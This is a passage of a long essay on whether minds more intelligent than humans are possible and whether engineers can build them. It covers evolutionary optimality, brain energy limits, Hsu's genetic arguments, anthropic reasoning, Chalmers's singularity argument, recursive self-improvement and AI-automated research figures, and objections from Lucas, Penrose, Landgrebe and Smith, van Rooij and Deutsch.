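Biologists have argued for decades about how close natural selection comes to the best possible design. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of splitting animals into separate traits and then inventing a reason why each was the best possible. Their title refers to the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on rounded arches has such spaces, but the artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics.

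Gould and Lewontin's best example of a bad explanation is David Barash's study of bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away. Before there were eggs, the returning males attacked the dummy and were also aggressive to their mates. In two later trials, after the eggs were laid, they were much less aggressive to both. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery when another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy from the first trial. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, found no such behaviour in males, and proposed a new reason why its absence was adaptive too.

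Gould and Lewontin described several ways a trait can evolve without being optimal. An organ can change because selection acts on something else that grows with it. A species can keep a body plan that doesn't suit its new way of life, as humans do by walking upright on a skeleton that evolved largely for four legs. Useful genes can also disappear by chance. A new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the population, so about 998 of every 1,000 mutations with a 0.1% advantage are lost.

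Chance matters most for traits that depend on many genes, because selection on each gene is then weak. When a harmful variant reduces reproductive success by about 1/N or less, where N is the effective population size, it often becomes permanent. If N was 10,000 for our ancestors, a variant that made someone slightly cleverer and raised reproductive success by less than about 0.01% would have spread or vanished largely by luck. Intelligence depends on many genes, so the human brain has probably accumulated many small disadvantages.

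Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990. A biologist who builds such a model lists the options open to an animal, chooses a measure of success, states the constraints, and calculates the best option. If the animal does something else, the biologist has probably misunderstood the constraints or the measure. Parker and Maynard Smith said that biologists use these models to test our understanding of adaptations, not to show that selection produces optimal solutions.

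Parker's own work on dung flies shows how this is useful. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of a female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less and keeps him from finding another female. Parker calculated that he should stop after about 41 minutes, and the average male stopped after about 36. The close match suggests that Parker had found the main trade-off, and the gap gave him a reason to look for something he had left out. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* also argues for separating the models from adaptationism, roughly the idea that selection is the only important influence on evolution.

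Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, complained that biologists who ask what traits are for are accused of believing that all animals are perfectly optimal. Few biologists on either side seem to believe this. Gould and Lewontin thought history and chance kept organisms from being optimal, while Parker and Maynard Smith claimed an optimum only under stated constraints. Neither view threatens premise 1. But Gould and Lewontin also insisted that organisms are integrated wholes, which is a reason to doubt that a brain can be improved one part at a time. Burden and colleagues found the same problem in robots, which have excellent parts that work badly together.

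### Why aren't we already cleverer?

Bostrom and Sandberg test any proposed improvement to human beings by asking, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. A larger or more active brain once risked starvation and a fatal birth, but many people now have more food than they need and can have a caesarean. The same reasoning gives less support to drugs that keep people awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so sleeping less could cause harm that plentiful food doesn't prevent.

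Another is that we value different things from those selection favoured. Someone might want to be better at mathematics even if it meant having fewer children. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that we have to say how the change would have reduced reproductive success, and then decide that we can accept that effect. If we can't say how it would have done so, the change may have a serious side effect that we haven't noticed.

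The last possibility is that evolution couldn't make the improvement because it lacked the materials, was stuck at a local optimum, or hadn't had enough time. It couldn't make silicon chips, for example. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, since evolution has often achieved with simple means what engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

A thinking machine passes this test easily. It can use hundreds of kilowatts, it doesn't have to be born, its makers can select it for mathematical ability rather than reproductive success, and it is made of materials that no animal could grow. This is probably the best general argument for premise 1.

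The evolutionary argument gives less support to premise 2. Bostrom and Sandberg were mostly discussing small changes to a brain that already works. They point out that fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads takes much less skill than designing a car. Building a mind from scratch is the harder job, and the evolutionary argument doesn't show that engineers can do it.

### Where the brain is hard to beat

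By some measures, evolution did extremely well. Christopher Cherniak studied the nervous system of a worm about a millimetre long, which has 11 clusters of neurons arranged along its body. These clusters could be arranged in about 40 million different orders (11 × 10 × 9 × … × 1). In 1994 he reported that the actual order needs less connecting fibre than any other.

Whether this is the best possible layout depends on which parts can be moved. In 2006 Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag found that rearranging the worm's individual neurons could reduce the wiring by 48%. For 95 areas of a macaque's cortex, the saving was 32%. They also found a likely reason for the extra fibre. Long connections let a signal reach its destination in fewer steps, so the nervous systems seem to use extra wiring to gain speed.

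The eye's sensitivity to light is close to a physical limit. A single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, can trigger a rod cell in the retina. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues tested whether people could notice one. In each trial, volunteers said which of two moments contained the photon. They were right 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, but 60% of the time when they felt most confident.

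No eye could detect less than one photon, yet most photons that enter our eyes never trigger a rod. The best laboratory detectors register more than 90% of the photons that reach them. But those detectors work only at a few degrees above absolute zero, while an eye has to work at body temperature inside an animal that is searching for food.

### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

The 20 watts that the brain uses would barely run a dim light bulb. Physics sets a lower limit on what some kinds of computing cost. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

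1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so the brain has enough energy for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

To judge how close the brain comes to the best possible design, we would need to know how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s was a plausible range, and put the probability of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

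The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how much detail about a neuron matters. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to decide when each of 100 billion neurons should fire, using models of increasing detail. The last column shows 7 × 10²¹ divided by each result.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Erasures the brain could afford per operation |
|---|---|---|
| The simple rule in many artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ | 700 million |
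| A simplified model of firing, by Eugene Izhikevich | 10¹⁵ | 7 million |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe electrical currents through the cell's surface | 10¹⁷ | 70,000 |
| An artificial network that imitates one detailed neuron | 10²¹ | 7 |
| A very detailed model of a neuron and its branches | perhaps 10²⁴ | 0.007 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about 7 million times as much energy per arithmetic operation (FLOP) as the minimum needed to erase one bit. This comparison may greatly overstate the room for improvement, because an ordinary chip may erase hundreds or thousands of bits to do one FLOP. If each FLOP took 1,000 erasures, the brain would use about 7,000 times the minimum.

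Carlsmith was estimating how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, and the brain itself may not do anything like arithmetic. For example, the brain doesn't have the energy to erase a bit for each of the 10²⁴ operations a second in the bottom row of the table. A computer might still need that many to simulate every branch of every neuron, just as it can take a huge calculation to predict the splash from a bucket of water.

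Landauer's limit is not a realistic target either. It excludes the energy needed to send signals and keep them reliable in a warm, noisy cell. In principle, a computer could also avoid much of the energy use the limit describes by never erasing information, although nobody has built a useful computer that works this way. The limit therefore leaves room for machines far more efficient than brains, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build them.

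Existing chips may be much closer to the brain's energy efficiency than one might expect, depending on how much computation the brain does. Nvidia's B200, which AI companies were using widely in 2025, can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so it uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which makes it about 22 times as efficient as the chip. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip is already about 4.5 times as efficient as the brain. If it does 10¹⁷, the brain is about 2,200 times as efficient as the chip.

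Nvidia advertises 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers for Rubin, its 2026 chip. At around 2,000 watts, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, only twice the brain's figure on Carlsmith's central estimate. This counts only the chip running at its peak speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed, and memory, networks and cooling need power too. Four-bit numbers can take only 16 values, but synapses may not be much more precise. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in part of a rat's brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits.

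Comparing whole tasks avoids the problem of units. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, or what a brain uses in 43 seconds. The machine therefore uses less energy than the brain of a person who would take ten minutes to write the same answer. That saving disappears if the answer is wrong and the person spends ten minutes finding out. An AI agent can also make many such requests during a long job.

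The brain may already use more energy per answer than a machine does, but Google's figure leaves out training, where the brain uses far less. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 using about 30.8 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. This comes to up to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 6,000 times what a brain uses from birth to the age of 20. However, Meta can copy the trained model as often as it likes, while every child has to learn from scratch.

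### How good could a human brain be?

Human brains differ a great deal in what they can do, although they all use similar materials and about the same power. The physicist Stephen Hsu opened an article on this subject with Lev Landau's scale for ranking theoretical physicists, on which someone in the first class had ten times the impact of someone in the second. Landau put Bohr, Heisenberg and Dirac in the first class and himself, for most of his life, at 2.5. Impact depends on luck and on being first as well as on ability. But if ability explains even a small part of these differences in impact, the average brain is well below the best that biology can do.

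Hsu thinks the best possible human brain is far better than Dirac's. In a Nautilus article, excerpted on his blog as *Genius (Nautilus Magazine)* (2014), he argues that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each raising or lowering it by a tiny amount. He wrote that a person engineered to have the better version of every one might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would be more than 1,000 IQ points.

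A coin-toss example shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose that 10,000 variants matter equally, and that a separate fair coin toss decides whether someone has the good version of each. The average person has 5,000 good versions, and the standard deviation is √10,000/2, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 is therefore 5,000/50, or 100, standard deviations above average.

Nobody gets near this by chance. Hsu estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. The luckiest of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, with roughly 5,335 heads. On this model, even the cleverest person in history had the worse version of nearly half the variants. Hsu concedes that an IQ score of 1,000 may mean nothing, but he is confident that someone at that level would far exceed anyone who has ever lived.

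The biologist PZ Myers harshly criticized Hsu's plan in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), comparing it to turning the knob on every gene up to its maximum and saying that no one really knows what even an IQ of 100 means. He also noted that 10,000 genes would be about half the human genome, and asked what else those genes do in the body. Hsu was counting variants rather than whole genes, but the question is a good one. A variant that helps the brain a little might harm the heart a little, and nobody has seen what happens when thousands of such effects occur together.

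A more serious problem is that Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up, however many a person has. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have about half of the good versions, and they can't check whether the effect is the same in someone who has all of them. Height shows how this assumption can fail. If the average man is 175 cm tall and the standard deviation is 7 cm, a man 100 standard deviations above average would be 8.75 metres tall, five times the normal height. With the same proportions, he would weigh 125 times as much, but his bones would have only 25 times the cross-sectional area. The stress on them would be five times normal, and a leg would probably break when he stood up.

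Selective breeding has nonetheless taken some animals far outside their original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same food. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 strain about 4.2 kg. So effects can keep adding up far beyond the range seen in the original flock. But selection for one trait harmed others, as it did in the guppies. The modern birds are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration the food of those they keep for breeding.

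Premise 1 requires far less than 1,000 IQ points. Even if the variants' effects added up for only a tenth of the distance Hsu calculated, the result would be 10 standard deviations above average, well beyond the 6.7 we would expect from the luckiest person who ever lived. It seems quite likely that a healthy human brain could be that good, though nobody has shown it. But that brain would still be human, so Hsu's argument gives us as much reason to expect cleverer people as cleverer machines.

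## Can engineers find a better design than evolution did?

People can know that a better design exists without being able to find it. A computer can show in seconds that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, has smaller factors, but nobody has announced what they are. Minds better than ours are probably possible, but premise 2 is that people can find a design for one.

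### If evolution could do it

Optimists usually argue that engineers should produce a mind much sooner than evolution did, because they can pursue that goal deliberately and evolution had no goal. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, added that intelligence had evolved several times. His examples included octopuses, crows and the domestic elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks before stealing bananas at night.

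Moravec used evolution's timescale to judge how hard the problem was. By his dates, evolution went from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from those vertebrates to us in three stages of about 300 million years each. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. They took about 30 years over each stage, ten million times faster than evolution, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010".

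He also estimated the computing power they would need. If each of 40 billion neurons can change state 1,000 times a second, a brain handles about 4 × 10¹³ bits a second, a few million times as many as a typical research computer of the 1970s. The cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so he expected a machine that powerful to cost ten million dollars by the start of the next century. Supercomputers reached roughly that speed by about 2000, though at a higher price. But nobody knew how to program them to think like people, and there were still no truly smart machines by the end of 2010.

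The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after that, unless something (a "defeater") prevents it.

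Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster. The other is that the brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Doing this for a particular brain is called whole brain emulation. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years.

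### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, found a gap in the argument from evolution. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that looks into its origins will find that evolution produced it, as long as the universe is big enough for this to happen somewhere. Our own existence fits both cases equally well, so it can't show how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, just as a survey of lottery winners can't show the odds of winning.

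Some philosophers reject this reasoning. Under a rule called the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers, so the rule multiplies the odds of easy evolution by that factor, and hardly anything biologists could discover would outweigh it. But anyone who follows the rule and thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are infinitely many, which seems too strong a conclusion to reach without making any observations.

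The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with echolocation, which bats use but observers don't need in order to exist. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must therefore come from things that weren't necessary for us to exist.

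Evolution didn't have to produce clever octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. So did crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal probably wasn't exceptionally hard.

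In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such animals. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person may be very hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which octopuses, crows and people all inherited. Eyes have a somewhat similar history. They evolved separately in many animals, but all use related light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor.

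Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but that doesn't show it is hard to evolve, because the first species to evolve it may usually prevent a second from doing so. People have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and every other kind of human is extinct.

The timing of evolution also provides some evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably evaporate the oceans in a little over a billion years. Suppose human-level intelligence required n hard steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen within the habitable time T, the chance that all of them happen by an earlier time t is about (t/T)ⁿ.

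The economist Robin Hanson applied this model to Earth. If T is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ is 0.21, so 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours did. With 100 hard steps, the figure is about two in ten billion. We can therefore be fairly confident that our evolution didn't take hundreds of hard steps. But the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step was, so a single step that would normally take a trillion years would leave the same record as one that would normally take 20 billion.

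Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary argument survives in a weaker form. It also assumes that engineers can solve any problem that wasn't extremely hard for evolution, which evolution can't show. Even if human intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, engineers don't need the same luck, because they have billions of human brains to study. What they could learn from those brains is a separate question, but selection effects are a much smaller problem for engineers who plan to copy a brain than for those who plan to search from scratch.

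### The cost of rerunning evolution

Engineers could search from scratch by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take if the simulation included as many neurons as evolution had to work with. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they rounded up to 10²⁵ to include other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were.

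The bottom of that range looks too low. Their simplest model uses at least one operation a second for each of the 10²⁵ neurons, so running it a billion times faster than life would take at least 10³⁴ operations a second. A million of Nvidia's B200 chips could do about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second at their peak, which is trillions of times too few.

The programmers wouldn't have to simulate every neuron that evolved, though. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immunity to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they found no good basis for choosing between these figures. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring even 10⁴⁴ down to 10¹⁹, well within reach of a large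 data centre in 2026, while a reduction of 5 would leave even the least demanding simulation far out of reach.

Frontier developers have avoided this problem by using a more directed kind of search. Mutation changes genes at random, while a training program calculates how to adjust each of a model's billions of numbers to reduce its errors. The success of this method is better evidence for premise 2 than anything in the fossil record, because no selection effect guarantees that we would observe it. But the developers trained their models largely on human writing, so they relied on the products of minds that evolution had already made.

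### Getting past the human level

Chalmers argues that AI more intelligent than people will soon follow human-level AI if people produce the human-level AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, he points out, because people can't have cleverer babies by getting better at it. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since making a copy of a brain more accurate only makes it more like that brain. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

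Developers have extended machine learning many times since Chalmers wrote, but a method can be extendible only up to a certain level. Training a model only to predict what people write does little to make it write better than the best of them. Developers partly avoid this limit by also rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, such as working programs. That helps less with tasks where nobody can tell whether the answer is right.

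Someone who doubts the step to AI+ could also say that people can't build minds cleverer than their own. Chalmers finds this implausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of our engineering fell exactly at our own level. The best explanation I can think of is that models learn by imitating people, but developers already have other ways to train them.

Chalmers then considers what could prevent AI++. Structural obstacles would keep improvements from compounding, for example because each gain is smaller than the last. Correlation obstacles would confine the growth to abilities that matter less to us, so a machine might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or making peace.

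The remaining obstacles are defeaters. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem for the whole argument is a situational defeater, namely that human life may end before anyone builds such a machine. Other defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+ or prevent others from building it, and an AI+ may decide that creating a cleverer successor isn't in its interest.

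Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, so even if his argument works, it shows only what will happen if nobody chooses otherwise. Premise 4 adds a claim he doesn't make, that people will not forgo the rewards.

### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

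*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is less than 1 and grows exponentially if k is more than 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not appeared after a delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

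For an AI that improves itself, k would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The delay would be short if the AI could rewrite its own software and long if it had to wait for a new chip factory. Even a k below 1 could matter, since one unit of improvement would eventually become 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), units, which is ten when k is 0.9. Yudkowsky stresses that an AI differs from a uranium pile and that nobody can calculate its k as Fermi calculated the pile's.

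Yudkowsky thinks human evolution suggests that k could be high. Evolution took a few million years to turn ape-like ancestors into *Homo sapiens*, and the later gains in intelligence didn't take exponentially longer than the earlier ones. Since then, people have used farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but they couldn't enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could do both. But he also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries run out and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would.

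Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that progress will probably slow, because good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but only by spending vastly more, because their research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

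Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He thinks a small difference in design ability led to a computer rather than nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. These are good objections, and one example can't show that a trend will last for 49 generations.

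Thorstad also makes a weaker argument, citing research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another is ten times as likely to win as to lose, ignoring draws, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. Whether that counts as linear or exponential progress depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. By that definition, a program becomes less intelligent if it needs a million times the computing power to play slightly better chess.

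Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He grants, for the sake of argument, that they may approach human intelligence. Even if he is right, machines could still surpass us, for example by becoming 20% better than the best human at everything and then improving no further.

### AI research by AI

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a way to combine these views. Its model compares how strongly improvements in AI speed up research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In a simple version, where A is the ability of the best AI system, the system's contribution to research grows as Aᵃ and the difficulty of further progress grows as Aᵇ, so the growth rate of A is proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ.

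Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If a − b is 0.5, each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. If a − b is −0.5, each takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 75 years. The first doubling takes a year in both cases, so a year of fast progress isn't good evidence that each improvement in AI is making the next one come faster.

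Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In September 2026 it announced an R&D Automation Index based on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

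Despite this rapid change, research may have become less than twice as fast. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the 64% or so at AL3 also went 1.5 times as fast, research would be about 1.9 times as fast. The assumed speedups are invented, and a share of the work may not equal the same share of the time. But the results fit Anthropic's August Risk Report, which said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

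Part of the reason is that people have to check the work, which also limits software releases. Human code review has already become the slow step at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Developers could automate the checking too, but then they would have to trust the automated checks.

Anthropic's figures have other weaknesses. The company drew them from its own work records and acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI systems may be poor judges of work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Surveying staff isn't clearly better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised an earlier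 Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of its own employees, so they may soon be able to check the figures.

Even accurate figures might not settle whether AI can keep improving itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes feedback loops, which nearly every technology has, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. They note that some writers think fully automating AI research would be enough for this, but it need not be, since automated researchers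 could also run out of easy ideas. In 2026 developers were buying far more computing power than ever before, so nobody could observe what AI would have achieved without that growth.

### Could anything stop machines at the human level?

The brain is proof that matter can think as well as humans do. Critics who think machines can't match human cognition therefore have to find a relevant difference between brains and machines that engineers can't remove. Those who think machines can match it but not surpass it have to explain why the human level is the highest possible.

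The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought in 1961 that he had found such a difference in Gödel's theorem, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a computer is a system like F, and that a human mathematician can see that G is true when the computer can't prove it. He concluded that, since this works for any computer, the human mind can't be one.

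The argument is weak because the mathematician knows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human mind. Lucas has a similar limitation. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

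Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would block only one route to a complete artificial mind, because, as Chalmers points out, an artificial mind doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. Penrose thought the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but they would still be physical processes, and engineers might learn to use them. The argument also wouldn't stop ordinary computers from surpassing us at nearly everything, including most of mathematics, because mathematicians rarely need to prove a computer's Gödel statement.

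In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith describe the human mind as part of a complex system that is always changing, responds to its surroundings, and never settles into a pattern that a sample of its past behaviour could represent. They say that mathematicians can't model such systems adequately, though they can model the orbits of planets. They conclude that computers can't have general intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

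This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will predict exactly what a particular person will do. But matching a mind doesn't require predicting it. You can't predict what your neighbour will say next, and you have no mathematical model of her brain, yet you can hold a conversation as well as she can. Engineers don't need such a model to train a neural network either. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted with both a human and GPT-4.5 for five minutes judged the machine to be the human 73% of the time. Longer or stranger conversations are a harder test, but this result is at least some evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction.

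If Landgrebe and Smith are right, emulating a brain exactly is probably impossible, and machines may always do badly in situations unlike any in their training. Machines could still surpass us wherever the past is a good enough guide to the future, which probably includes a lot of paid work.

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues considered an engineer who has plenty of examples of how people behave in different situations and wants to find a program that behaves like a person in new ones, at least noticeably more often than chance. They proved mathematically that this problem is intractable in general. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is false, the time that any method needs soon exceeds all practical limits as the situations become more complex. They concluded that nobody will create human-like intelligence this way in the foreseeable future.

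Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. Roughly, the assumption allows almost any relation between situations and behaviour, but human behaviour is much more regular than that. A particular learning system also has built-in biases towards some patterns over others, and it can learn quickly if those biases suit the data. Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and taking these biases into account, and he regards both as serious barriers.

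A problem can be intractable in general even when many real cases of it can be solved. Finding the shortest route through every point on a map is intractable in general, but computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip. Children also manage to learn from examples, presumably because evolution gave them suitable preferences. Moreover, van Rooij and colleagues were writing about machines that learn to behave like people, and even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate us wouldn't show that they can't outdo us. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and then beat the strongest existing program.

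The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think as we do but denies that there is a higher level for them to reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". He thinks we are universal in much the way that Turing's computers are, so a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, nothing is beyond us in the way that calculus is beyond a dog, and a superintelligence could have more speed and memory but not a different kind of understanding.

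Deutsch may be right that there is such a threshold, although nobody has proved it. His view conflicts with Vinge's "strongly superhuman" minds but allows "weakly superhuman" ones, which differ from us only in speed, possibly by a very large factor. At one arithmetic operation a second, a person would need about 71 million years to do what a B200 chip can do in one second. Someone who could understand an explanation only after 1,000 lifetimes of study is hardly better off than someone who could never understand it. Universal explainers can also differ greatly in how good their guesses are. Einstein came up with general relativity, for example, though almost anyone might eventually understand it.

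Deutsch answers that people could use technology to add speed and memory to their own minds. That would close the gap only if they learned to improve brains as quickly as engineers improve machines.

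## Is biology a good guide to the best design for a mind?

The human brain is the one working example that engineers can study when building a mind. It shows that a mind is possible, but that doesn't make it a good blueprint. A mind's cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of its parts, including how they connect and learn. Evolution has produced only a few architectures, so engineers who copy the human one may spend decades refining a mediocre design while better ones go untried.

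### One design among many

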